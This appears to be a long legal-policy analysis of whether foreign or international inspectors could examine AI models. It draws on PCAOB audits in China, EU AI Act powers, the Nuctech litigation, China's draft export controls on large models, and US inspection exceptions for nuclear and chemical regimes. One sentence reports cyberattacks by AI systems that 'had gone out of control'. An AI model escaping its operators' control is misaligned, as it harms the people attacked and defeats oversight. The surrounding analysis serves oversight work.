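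The arrangement was still working in 2026, but American officials had begun to doubt it. The PCAOB (2026) issued an inspection report on KPMG's Hong Kong firm in January. In February the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether access was still "robust". Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, describes suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In July the board revoked the registration of Zhen Hui, a small Hong Kong firm, over faults in six audits. According to Ho (2026), in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*, the board also fined the firm and its managing partner $60,000 and barred the partner from the profession.

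### Why the audit deal worked, and where AI differs

The PCAOB credits Congress, whose threat of delisting gave Chinese companies, and the officials responsible for them, a strong reason to want inspections to succeed. The timing supports this explanation, because the protocol came within two years of the Act, after more than a decade of failed talks. Congress kept up the pressure in December 2022 by shortening the period before a trading ban to two years, and Williams warned that the board would act immediately if China obstructed it again, as Caproasia reports.

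Pressure alone had not worked on the audit firms, which could not authorise the disclosure. The protocol succeeded partly because the Chinese agencies that had been blocking access signed it. They then had to change their own rules, including one that Chinese regulators should lead any such inspection in China.

The papers may also have become less sensitive. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life Insurance, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Whatever their reasons, their departure meant that American inspectors would have less reason to read papers on companies close to the Chinese state.

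AI inspectors would probably have less leverage than the PCAOB. A Chinese company that wants American investors has to accept American rules, but a Chinese AI developer can earn its money at home, and several give their weights away. The EU could threaten to close its market, which would matter to developers that sell there but very little to a military laboratory. An AI agreement would also have to be reciprocal. The PCAOB inspects Chinese firms because they chose to serve the American market, but China is unlikely to admit inspectors to its best laboratories without asking for the same access to American ones.

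Most countries had already accepted PCAOB inspections, so China was refusing something its trading partners allowed, but no comparable custom exists for AI. Model weights also differ from audit papers because an inspector who copies them can use the model, rather than only learn a company's secrets. AI inspections would also be hard to hold in Hong Kong, as the PCAOB's were, because moving training data there from Beijing counts as an export from the mainland.

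The PCAOB precedent shows that Chinese data law need not prevent intrusive inspections by a rival country's officials. Article 36 was already in force when the inspectors arrived, but the Chinese government could approve disclosures that the firms could not lawfully make on their own.

### The EU's power to demand information and access

The EU can now demand from AI developers what Article 36 forbids Chinese companies to hand over without approval. Three provisions of the AI Act matter here:

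- Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, either to check compliance when the information is insufficient or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
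- Article 101 lets it fine a provider that refuses. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 92 does not mention weights. The AI Office could argue that they are among the "further" technical means, particularly if queries could not answer its question. A developer could reply that the Commission must choose the least intrusive method that works.

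These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* finds that it does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

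The AI Office first used them on 24 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and were less simple than the office's term "simple" requests suggests, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not say which companies received them, so it is unclear whether any were Chinese (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October the Commission also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by AI systems that had gone out of control (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

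All the reported demands were for information, not for access to a model. The European Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with informal technical talks. The Commission may also lack the staff for many deep inspections. Its AI Office has 140 staff members, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to the title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

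But *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. A developer that cannot legally show its model to the AI Office may therefore lose the European market as well as paying a fine.

### The Nuctech case

European courts are already dealing with a similar conflict over Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024, European Commission officials searched its offices in Poland and the Netherlands to find out whether Chinese subsidies were distorting competition. They demanded employees' emails stored on servers in China, from 21 mailboxes according to Nuctech's lawyers, Van Bael & Bellis (2026). China Daily reports that Nuctech refused, citing the Data Security Law. A company that obstructs such an inspection risks a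 fine of up to 1% of its turnover, plus daily penalties.

Nuctech's European subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to suspend the inspection. According to the law firm Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024), they argued that international law did not let the Commission compel them to produce documents from outside the EU, that they had no access to the mailboxes, and that Chinese law, including criminal law, prohibited disclosure. The court's president rejected the request in August 2024.

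The Vice-President of the Court of Justice rejected their appeal in March 2025, mainly because they had not shown that complying would cause serious and irreparable harm. The judge treated Chinese fines as a financial loss, and found the possible criminal penalties, suspension of business and loss of licences too uncertain or too poorly supported by evidence. Both rulings were interim, so neither settled whether the Commission could demand the emails.

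At a hearing on the main case in April 2026, Nuctech said it had handed over information "under duress", at the risk of breaking Chinese law. *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid* (Crofts, 2026) reports that the judges asked whether a company could undermine the EU's powers by how it organised its computer systems. An AI developer that blocked its European staff from its Chinese servers might face the same question. The General Court had not ruled by June.

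On 15 May 2026, China's Ministry of Justice declared the Commission's demands improper and barred all organisations and individuals from carrying them out or helping to do so. It acted under regulations the Chinese government had issued a month earlier. The ministry complained of "broad and unnecessary" demands for information in China. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) explains that the order also covers third parties such as lawyers and technical staff. China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026) reports that the ministry issued a second order on 19 August, about an EU investigation of the online retailer JD.com.

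These orders are stricter in one way than Article 36, which lets a company ask for approval, because an order means the government has already refused. An order might also help the company in a European court, since judges could no longer call the risk under Chinese law speculative. Geopolitechs doubts that it would help enough. When Chinese banks cited secrecy rules to withhold loan records in earlier EU trade cases, the Commission relied on less favourable evidence from elsewhere, and the EU's courts largely supported it.

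Neither order concerned AI, but Simmons & Simmons expect the final ruling on Nuctech to affect the EU's other powers of investigation, possibly including those over AI. The comparison is limited because Articles 91 and 92 do not let the AI Office search a developer's premises, and some Chinese developers have no European subsidiary with computers that could access the files. The office would have to rely on fines and the threat of exclusion from the market.

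### How American and British courts treat such conflicts

American courts also refuse to treat a foreign ban as a complete defence. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1987 *Aérospatiale* decision, which followed the crash of a French aircraft in Iowa. The victims wanted technical documents from France, where a statute made it a crime to hand them over. The court held that American judges could still order disclosure and did not have to go through the French government first. Judges should weigh factors such as the importance of the documents, whether the information is available elsewhere, and both countries' interests.

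This gives a company more room to argue than the EU's trade cases suggest, but Geopolitechs finds that American judges usually favour disclosure. British courts have been more cautious about ordering foreign companies to produce documents from abroad, in some cases because Parliament had not clearly given the regulator that power. A commentary hosted by NYU contrasts those rulings with the one against Nuctech.

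Judges in these cases mostly decide what their own law requires. They cannot lift the foreign ban, so a company that obeys the court may still face punishment at home.

### What a developer can do

Suppose a developer in Beijing sells its model in Europe, and the AI Office asks for its training records and access to its weights. Few developers would break Chinese law to comply, because the Chinese authorities could close the business and the managers live in China. They would probably refuse even though the EU's maximum fine is at least 20 times the maximum under the DSL, which makes breaking Chinese law cheaper if only those fines are counted.

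The developer's best course is to apply for Chinese approval immediately and show the AI Office that it has done so. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* draws a similar lesson from the Nuctech case. While waiting, the developer can let the AI Office query the model remotely and can supply documents it already keeps in Europe. The model's new answers are probably not data "stored" in China in the ordinary sense, although no Chinese authority seems to have confirmed this. If China refuses approval, the developer may have to withdraw the model from the EU.

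A government-to-government arrangement would serve the developer better. China says foreign authorities should obtain data through judicial assistance or agreements between states, not directly from companies. Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called for more dialogue with the EU even as it defended the order on JD.com. The audit protocol suggests that China is open to such agreements in practice.

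The United States has no general equivalent of Article 36, so an American developer can normally answer the AI Office's questions and give it access to a model. A conflict could arise if the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement like the one it imposed on Anthropic in June 2026, because the AI Office is also a foreign person. But such a broad requirement would also stop the developer from offering the model to European customers, and the AI Office would have less reason to demand access to a model that nobody in the EU could use.

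A narrower American control would be more awkward for the developer. If the United States required a licence to show the weights to any foreign person but did not restrict remote use, the developer could keep selling the model in Europe but could not lawfully show the AI Office the weights if asked. It would have to seek a licence and, in the meantime, persuade the office to accept queries to the model or tests that the developer ran itself. Articles 91 and 92 make no express exception for foreign export controls, so the developer would depend on the office's willingness to wait.

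## China's export controls on AI technology

A Chinese developer with permission to send data abroad and approval to give them to a foreign authority may still need a licence from the commerce authorities, because a model can also count as technology. China lists the technologies it controls in the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. For years the catalogue barely covered large AI models. In October 2026 the government proposed adding the most capable ones, and companies have had to register certain exports of them since the day of the proposal.

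### How the catalogue works

The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and on government regulations about importing and exporting technology. According to *On China's Export Restrictions on Manufacturing Technology for EV Battery Cathode Materials* (2025), a note from the Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC, China drew it up when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, as a list of exceptions to a new general rule of open trade. At first it had little to do with security, but the 2020 revision added high technology with security uses. A separate statute, the Export Control Law, governs dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

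The Commerce Ministry explained the three categories of technology in July 2025. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. Companies can export everything else without a licence, but they must register the contract.

Under the technology regulations, a company must go through two reviews to get a licence. It first applies to the commerce authorities, who review the technology together with the science authorities and have 30 working days to answer. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent, which allows the company to hold substantive negotiations with the foreign recipient and sign a contract. The company then submits the contract, and the authorities have another 15 working days to grant or refuse the licence. The two reviews can take up to nine weeks in total, not counting the negotiations. This order is awkward for testing because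 a developer would have to apply before it could agree with a foreign institute on what the test would involve.

Some AI was already on the restricted list. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, the ministries added speech interfaces and software that recommends content by analysing user data. In December 2023 they cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, which the law firm Han Kun (2024) expected to help AI companies expand abroad. The next revision, included in the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), mostly concerned construction and battery technology. No entry covered large language models as such, so a developer could usually send one to a foreign tester without a technology export licence.

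### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 (2026), which proposes 40 additions to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit 14 of them and restrict 26, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports. The fullest account of the technical annex is Rong's *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine. The main AI entries are these:

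| Technology | Proposed status |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on core data | Prohibited |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| AI that writes and mutates malicious code | Prohibited |
| Large models trained on important data | Restricted |
| Core technology of large models above set thresholds | Restricted |
| Agents above set performance levels | Restricted |
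| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Design of advanced AI and memory chips, and technology for clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips | Restricted |

A large model's core technology would be restricted if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in capability. The American control on model weights that BIS removed in November used the same 10^26 figure.

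The second test covers models that the first would miss. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each word they process, which greatly reduces the computation needed to train them. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them at a time would have to train on more than 300 trillion words or fragments of words to reach 10^26 operations, but it meets the parameter test however little it is trained. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). Rong adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

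The top-ten test is the least predictable. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting, says the rankings may concern performance, use or efficiency, but the draft does not name them. A model could therefore drop out of the controls because American companies released several better ones that month. A developer that agreed to a test of its next model would not know, when it signed, whether the export would need a licence.

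The tests for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) are more precise. Rong reports that an agent technology is restricted if, for example, it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps. A technology can also qualify if it runs at least 60 agents together or chooses correctly among 200 or more outside tools, provided it meets further accuracy requirements. Giving an inspector the program that turns a model into an agent might therefore require a licence even if the model was below every threshold.

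### Models trained on important or core data

China's data laws leave open whether a model takes on the legal class of its training data. In the draft, the ministries propose that it would for technology exports. Exports of models trained on important data would be restricted and exports of models trained on core data prohibited, whatever the model's size, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *What China's "AI Ban" Is About* (2026), a post from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV.

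This rule is blunter than one based on whether anyone could extract the data from the model. Officials would not have to settle a technical question that nobody can answer with certainty, and the rule suits cases such as a model trained on a military supplier's records. But reports of the draft mention no minimum amount of data, so one important dataset could be enough to trigger the rule, and a developer could then avoid it only by retraining the model without that dataset.

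Under the rule, the uncertainty about which data are important would also affect export law. The Cyberspace Administration has promised leniency only for data exports, and the Commerce Ministry has made no similar promise.

### Access from abroad, public technology and automatic licences

The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that the main test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines is therefore an export. Letting foreigners use the model through a programming interface (API), an app, a website or hosted software is not an export, and neither is installing a lightweight version on a device. The spokesperson did not mention weights, but installing a model requires them, so the draft in effect covers them.

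The ministries had considered going further. In July, Chinese authorities discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report recounted in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that the draft reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China and selling access abroad. That explanation fits the text well and suggests that the exemption for remote use exists to help companies sell their products, and that the government could narrow it if secrecy came to matter more than those sales.

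BIS traditionally drew much the same line between technology and hosted services, but the Commerce Department departed from it in its letter to Anthropic.

Technology that is already public, through an open release or an academic paper, would stay outside the Chinese controls. AISI could download the published weights of Kimi K3 and test them in London without approval from the Chinese government. Yuyuan Tantian argues that many institutes and governments can test a model for dangers once its weights are open, because testing costs far less than training. But the training code and methods behind an open model may still be secret, and an inspector could not rely on the exclusion to obtain them or to test the model before its release.

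Publishing a restricted model counts as an export, and the ministries propose an automatic licence for it, under which the exporter reports the transfer and can go ahead almost at once. The same treatment would apply when a Chinese company runs its own computing centre abroad, conducts joint research with foreign resources or helps set international standards. Exports for capacity building, technology sharing and rule-making among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025, would get further help.

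Yuyuan Tantian contrasts this with American controls, which sort countries into groups. The contrast is only partly fair. The Chinese thresholds apply equally to exports to London and Moscow, but the better terms for members of one organisation distinguish between countries, and the ministry can make other such distinctions when it decides on licences.

### The registration duty

None of the proposed bans or licence requirements applies yet. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December. Finalising it may take months, since the previous revision was published as a draft in January 2025 and in final form that July, and the one before that took about a year. The AI entries may also change, since the ministries narrowed several entries on advanced technology in 2023 after companies objected.

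In the meantime, exporters have to register. Under the announcement, the duty runs from 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it includes exports that had begun but not finished by that date. It covers four cases:

- A company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad.
- A company licenses technology in China for use abroad.
- The owner or actual controller of the technology becomes a foreign entity.
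- The Commerce Ministry tells a company to register for some other reason.

The exporter states who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. The ministry leaves exporters to judge whether their technology is on the list. The announcement does not say that a company must wait for approval after registering. The last case gives the ministry some of the flexibility that BIS gets from an "is informed" letter, but it requires the exporter to report, not to obtain a licence.

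DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, were the first companies known to have registered. Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 22 October, six days after the duty began, that both had registered and then completed open releases and licensing abroad, so registration can evidently be quick. The post did not name the models, the foreign recipients or the terms. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) notes that neither company had replied to Reuters. The headline's "cleared" is stronger than the Chinese wording, which says only that the companies went through the registration formalities. Their experience is good evidence that Beijing still tolerates open releases, but weak evidence about how officials would handle a request to give an unreleased model to a foreign government.

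### The Manus case

The government had already blocked the transfer of an AI company, Manus, without using the catalogue. Manus, which became known in spring 2025 for an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore that summer. In December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment.

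In April an office of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus under the rules for security review of foreign investment and told the parties to unwind it. According to Rong, Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was independent again.

A foreign investment review gave the government a simpler way to stop the sale than the catalogue did, because the government could block the whole purchase without identifying a listed technology. Rong thinks the case helped prompt this year's revision, and the duty to register a change of control seems aimed at similar deals. The Manus case suggests that a developer cannot rely on avoiding Chinese export law by moving its staff to Singapore and receiving inspectors there. Technology developed in China has to leave China at some point, and the authorities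 can examine that step later.

### Giving restricted weights to a foreign institute

The technology regulations define an export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or "economic and technical cooperation". The definition includes patent licences, transfers of know-how and technical services.

If AISI asked for a copy of an unreleased Chinese model with 3 trillion parameters to test on its own machines in London, sending the weights would be an export. The developer would keep ownership but allow a foreign body to use its technology abroad, so at present it should register. Once the revised catalogue takes effect, the developer would need a licence, and the two rounds of review would probably take longer than the test.

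The transfer would not be exempt just because AISI pays nothing. Cooperation need not involve a price, and the ministries' plan to offer automatic licences for open releases also suggests that free transfers count as exports, since giving a model away would otherwise need no licence. The registration form has a field for the export's expected value, which suggests that its drafters had commercial deals in mind, but a developer could presumably enter zero.

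The developer could more easily put the model on its own servers in Europe and let AISI test it there, which would probably qualify for an automatic licence. The rules are less clear if the servers belong to a foreign cloud company, and researchers at Chinese laboratories have asked for guidance on this, according to EconoTimes. Another easier option might be to describe the test as joint research. But the ministry has not said whether a safety evaluation counts, and an institute that only examines a finished model is not obviously developing anything with the developer.

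Querying the model remotely from London is AISI's safest option under export law, because the ministry has expressly excluded API access from the controls. It has not said whether the exclusion also covers retraining the model through the developer's servers or recording its internal activations. Under the ministry's own test, retraining should be excluded as long as the new weights stay in China. Collecting a very large number of activations is riskier, as it is under American law.

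### Explaining training methods inside China

A visit is harder to classify. Suppose engineers in Beijing explain to visiting AISI staff how they trained the model. Unlike the EAR, the Chinese technology regulations have no provision on releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country, so on a literal reading the conversation is not an export.

But the visitors work for an institute in London and will take home what they learned. If the engineers explain their methods in enough detail for someone to repeat them, the developer has passed know-how to a foreign organisation, even if only the visitors' notes leave Beijing. A general account of how the company made the model refuse dangerous requests is different, because nobody could build a similar model from it. The present registration duty probably covers neither conversation, since the visitors acquire neither ownership of the methods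 nor a licence to use them. After the revision, the licence requirement could cover the detailed conversation.

The rules for dual-use technology are stricter. Announcement No. 28 of 2025, which made the latest revision to the catalogue, states that dual-use technology falls under export control. Under the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), a Chinese company exports a controlled item when it provides the item to a foreign organisation or individual, including as a gift or through cooperation. Announcement No. 62 of 2025, on rare-earth technology, also covers provision to foreigners inside China and names testing and teaching among the ways to export, which shows how the ministries word a rule when they want to control explanations as well as files. That announcement never applied to AI, and China suspended it until 10 November 2026 after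 trade talks with the United States, as Chambers Global Practice Guides' *International Trade* (2026) explains.

The technology regulations contain no similar wording, which is a fair argument that an explanation given in China is not an export under the catalogue. That argument would no longer apply to an AI technology that the ministry moved to the dual-use list. AI that finds software vulnerabilities is an obvious candidate, and this is one of the abilities that foreign institutes most want to examine.

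Once the ban took effect, the developer of a model trained on core data could not apply for a licence. Even remote testing would be legally doubtful, because the ministry's statement about APIs refers only to restricted models, not prohibited ones. If the secrecy rules allowed it, an inspector might still be able to examine the model in China and take home a conclusion that revealed nothing about how it works.

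## Exceptions for international inspectors, and what an AI agreement would need

American law already lets some foreign inspectors see controlled technology without a licence. A Chinese chemist who works for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can inspect controlled equipment at an American plant and ask the plant's engineers how it works. Nuclear inspectors have narrower exceptions. None of these exceptions covers a body that inspects AI, but they show how the US government admits international inspectors and what it withholds from them.

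### License Exception GOV

A licence exception allows an export, under stated conditions, that would otherwise need a licence because the item is on the control list, as BIS's *License Exceptions* explains. The one for governments and international bodies is called GOV. Its text, in the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, treats four groups of recipients differently:

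| Recipient | What it may receive | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its European counterpart, Euratom | Goods and software for official safeguards use | Technology, encryption items, the most sensitive listed items |
| OPCW | Goods and software for inspections, and controlled technology relating to an inspected site or to inspectors' training | Samples taken in the United States, most military items on BIS's list |
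| Agencies of "cooperating governments" | Most items for official use on those governments' territory | Encryption, cybersecurity and nuclear-related items |
| US agencies, and their programmes with foreign governments or international bodies | Items for official use or for the programme | Anything another law prohibits |

The nuclear part mainly covers inspectors' equipment. A company may send a surveillance camera and its software to the IAEA in Vienna, and the agency may take them to any country if it keeps control of them. Because this part does not cover technology, the same wording in an exception for AI inspectors would cover model weights only if they counted as software. BIS would first have to decide whether they do.

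The chemical part is a much better precedent. It covers technology that foreign members of the inspection team learn by looking at equipment or talking to staff, in the United States or abroad, and it lets them later apply abroad what they learned in the United States. AI inspectors would need the same protection, because someone who had studied training code in California would still know it when visiting a laboratory in Beijing. The exception requires strict protection of confidential business information. Citizens of a few countries also need BIS's permission before they use certain computers upgraded with equipment exported under GOV.

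The part on cooperating governments matters most for a national institute. If BIS restored a list entry for weights, an American developer could probably send a copy to AISI under this exception, because Britain is a cooperating government. BIS could prevent this by classing the weights as a cybersecurity item, and it might want to do so for a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5. An international body qualifies only if all its members are cooperating governments, so the United Nations and the World Bank do not qualify, and neither would an AI inspectorate that included China.

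An American agency could also arrange the transfer. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, might run a joint programme with AISI and have a developer supply the model. The developer would need a contract with the agency and a written authorisation naming the items and recipients, and the agreement with Britain would have to be in operation. An agency cannot use its own exemption merely to forward a package for a private company.

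The GOV exception would probably not have helped AISI in June 2026. It lifts requirements that come from the control list, but the Commerce Department imposed its requirement on Anthropic by letter, partly under a rule about military intelligence. A new exception for AI inspectors would have to expressly cover requirements imposed by letter, or BIS could suspend an inspection by sending one.

### Exceptions for weapons and nuclear information

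The ITAR have a general exception for government business, but none for a named inspectorate. Under the eCFR's *Transfers by or for the United States Government*, an American agency needs no licence to share a defense article or perform a defense service under a binding international agreement that provides for it. "Any agency" of the United States can be a party to the agreement, so it need not be a treaty approved by the Senate. A private company can make the transfer at the agency's written direction or under the agreement.

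This exemption does not override American arms embargoes. An agreement could let a British inspector examine a military model without a licence, but the embargo on China would still bar a Chinese colleague.

The Energy Department's Part 810 rules are more specific. The eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* authorises in advance any activity that implements the 1980 safeguards agreement between the United States and the IAEA, and the work of the agency's full-time employees. The authorisation excludes sensitive nuclear technology. It would not cover a new AI inspectorate, even if its staff read the same unclassified reactor information in a model's answers.

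Both inspection regimes separate access to a site from access to the weapons information there. According to BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, a plant owner's consent to an OPCW visit is not consent to reveal ITAR-controlled information. That information includes technical data on the most dangerous chemicals the convention covers, and inspectors need separate government authorisation to see such data. An AI agreement might need the same division, letting inspectors examine how a developer trained a model but not read the model's best answers about nerve agents.

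### What nuclear inspectors may see

The United States did not have to accept IAEA inspections, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them only of countries without nuclear weapons. It volunteered partly to show those countries that inspections would not put them at a commercial disadvantage, according to a BIS leaflet. It also negotiated a national security exclusion. In the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*, Congress found that the United States would allow no inspection of locations, information or activities "of direct national security significance". The US government decides for itself what the exclusion covers, under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017).

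At the sites that remain open, inspectors work under managed access. According to the eCFR's *Scope and conduct of complementary access*, an American host team may remove sensitive papers from offices and cover displays and equipment before the IAEA's inspectors see them. If this prevents the inspectors from answering their question, the hosts must make every reasonable effort to help them answer it another way. Inspectors normally may not read research data, personnel files or pricing data, and they may not remove or transmit any document, photograph or sample without the hosts' consent. But they can communicate freely with their headquarters.

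The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* adds limits that no host team can waive. American officials must accompany the inspectors at all times. Citizens of countries the State Department designates as sponsors of terrorism may not enter to inspect. The statute does not authorize anyone to give the IAEA classified information or Restricted Data.

Managed access would work fairly well for AI, because a developer could hide customer names and any projects or code unrelated to the agreement. The rule on research data would be a poor fit, because AI inspectors would come to see unreleased models and the experiments behind them, which are research data in the ordinary sense.

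The national security exclusion is the hardest part to copy for an AI agreement. It does little harm to the nuclear regime because everyone knows the United States has nuclear weapons, and the inspections there are not meant to find out whether it does. An AI agreement between the United States and China would presumably limit what both countries build. If each could exempt any laboratory it considered important to national security, inspectors might see only projects that raised no concern.

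### What chemical inspectors may see

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds all its members to the same ban, including countries that once had large stockpiles, so it is closer to an AI agreement between rivals. The treaty itself protects secrets, through its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The inspecting organisation, the OPCW, may ask only for the minimum information it needs. Inspectors may not record information unrelated to compliance that they learn by accident, and their reports may contain only relevant facts. Documents needed only for a particular plant can stay locked up there.

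Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the organisation. Five years may be long enough to protect an AI training method that competitors will soon discover anyway. Inspectors may not pass what they learn to any state, including their own. The Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity after a serious breach, but the organisation itself is not liable for the damage. An AI developer would find that a weak remedy, especially if model weights leaked, since punishing the inspector would not retrieve the copy.

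Congress added its own limits when it put the convention into American law. The statute, also in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires an FBI agent to accompany most inspections and denies inspectors access to research data unless the convention requires it. The president can object to an individual inspector, for example as a danger to national security or the American economy, and no court may review the objection. A similar rule in an AI agreement would solve one problem with mixed teams, because the United States could admit Chinese inspectors in general and still reject someone it believed to be an intelligence officer.

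Another provision of the U.S. Code lets the president refuse the inspection of any facility if the inspection may threaten national security. The convention contains no general right of refusal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the convention's supporters objected that this power violated one of the convention's basic premises and might give other countries an excuse to claim the same power.

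### Whether weights resemble a sample

The U.S. Senate (1997) agreed to approve the convention only if the president promised that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. Congress then put the ban in the statute, and License Exception GOV repeats it. Supporters of the ban feared that foreign analysts would learn trade or military secrets from the samples. Critics replied that other countries would have less confidence in results from laboratories in the United States.

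Once a chemical sample or a copy of the weights reaches a foreign laboratory, the host cannot see what else the analysts do with it. But a sample is only a small part of what a plant makes, while weights are the whole product, so handing them over is closer to giving inspectors a working duplicate of the factory. If Congress would not let chemical samples leave the country, it seems very unlikely to let a complete frontier model go to an international inspectorate.

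The comparison works better for small extracts. A few rows of the weights, some of the model's answers or a hundred training records might let an inspector check a developer's claim without giving away the model. American law has no single rule against exporting such extracts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Export of IAEA safeguards samples* exempts samples of nuclear material from export licensing when they go to the IAEA for safeguards. An AI agreement could likewise let agreed extracts leave the country while the complete weights stayed with the developer.

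The ban on chemical samples also shows how one country's restrictions can lead others to adopt the same ones. Chinese negotiators would be unlikely to let extracts from Chinese models leave China if extracts from American models could not leave the United States. Each side should therefore expect its inspectors to face the same restrictions abroad that it imposes on foreign inspectors.

### An ordinary licence

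The easiest way to admit AI inspectors is to apply for a licence under existing rules. In the United States, BIS decides on items under the EAR after other departments review the application, and the State Department decides on those under the ITAR. In China, the commerce authorities would decide on technology and the Cyberspace Administration on data, and the developer might also need approval to deal with a foreign authority.

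Licensing is enough for a friendly institute that tests a few models a year, especially if a licence covers named staff for several years. But any reviewing department can slow the process down, and a licence for one developer doesn't cover the next. Officials also can't authorise a transfer of Restricted Data outside the Atomic Energy Act, and the State Department would refuse to let a Chinese inspector see ITAR technical data. If an inspectorate needed a new licence for each visit, the host government could quietly block any visit it disliked.

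### A general licence or a new exception

A standing exception would remove that power over individual visits. BIS could add a paragraph to License Exception GOV, modelled on the one for the OPCW, that named the AI inspectorate and covered what its inspectors learned from observation, questions and agreed tests. The exception would probably not cover complete copies of the weights. BIS can make such a rule without first inviting comments, so the drafting might take weeks if the departments agreed.

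The ITAR exemption for Australia, Britain and the United States, in the eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, is another model for allies. A similar exemption for approved AI institutes would suit voluntary testing, but not an agreement that included China.

The Justice Department could issue a general licence under its rule on bulk personal data. In China, the Commerce Ministry has proposed automatic licences for some transfers and could add safety inspections to them. The Cyberspace Administration could exempt inspections from its export procedures, as it did for hotel bookings and some other transfers in 2024.

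The Defense Department and its Chinese counterpart would be the most likely opponents of the exception within their governments. A later administration could also repeal the exception as easily as an earlier one made it. The exception would only permit developers to admit inspectors, so a developer could still refuse.

### A statute

The US government would probably need an act of Congress to compel a developer to admit foreign inspectors. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that agencies would need new legislation to license AI models. American courts now apply a "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency may not claim a power of great economic or political importance unless Congress has clearly granted it. Compulsory inspections by foreigners would raise the same objection as licensing.

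The chemical weapons statute shows how Congress might write a law for AI inspections. BIS asks the plant's owner for consent and, if it has no answer within four hours, seeks a warrant. The warrant matters because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. An AI developer might also demand compensation, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government may have to pay a company when it discloses the company's trade secrets. A court order would let the inspection go ahead while the developer pursued its claim.

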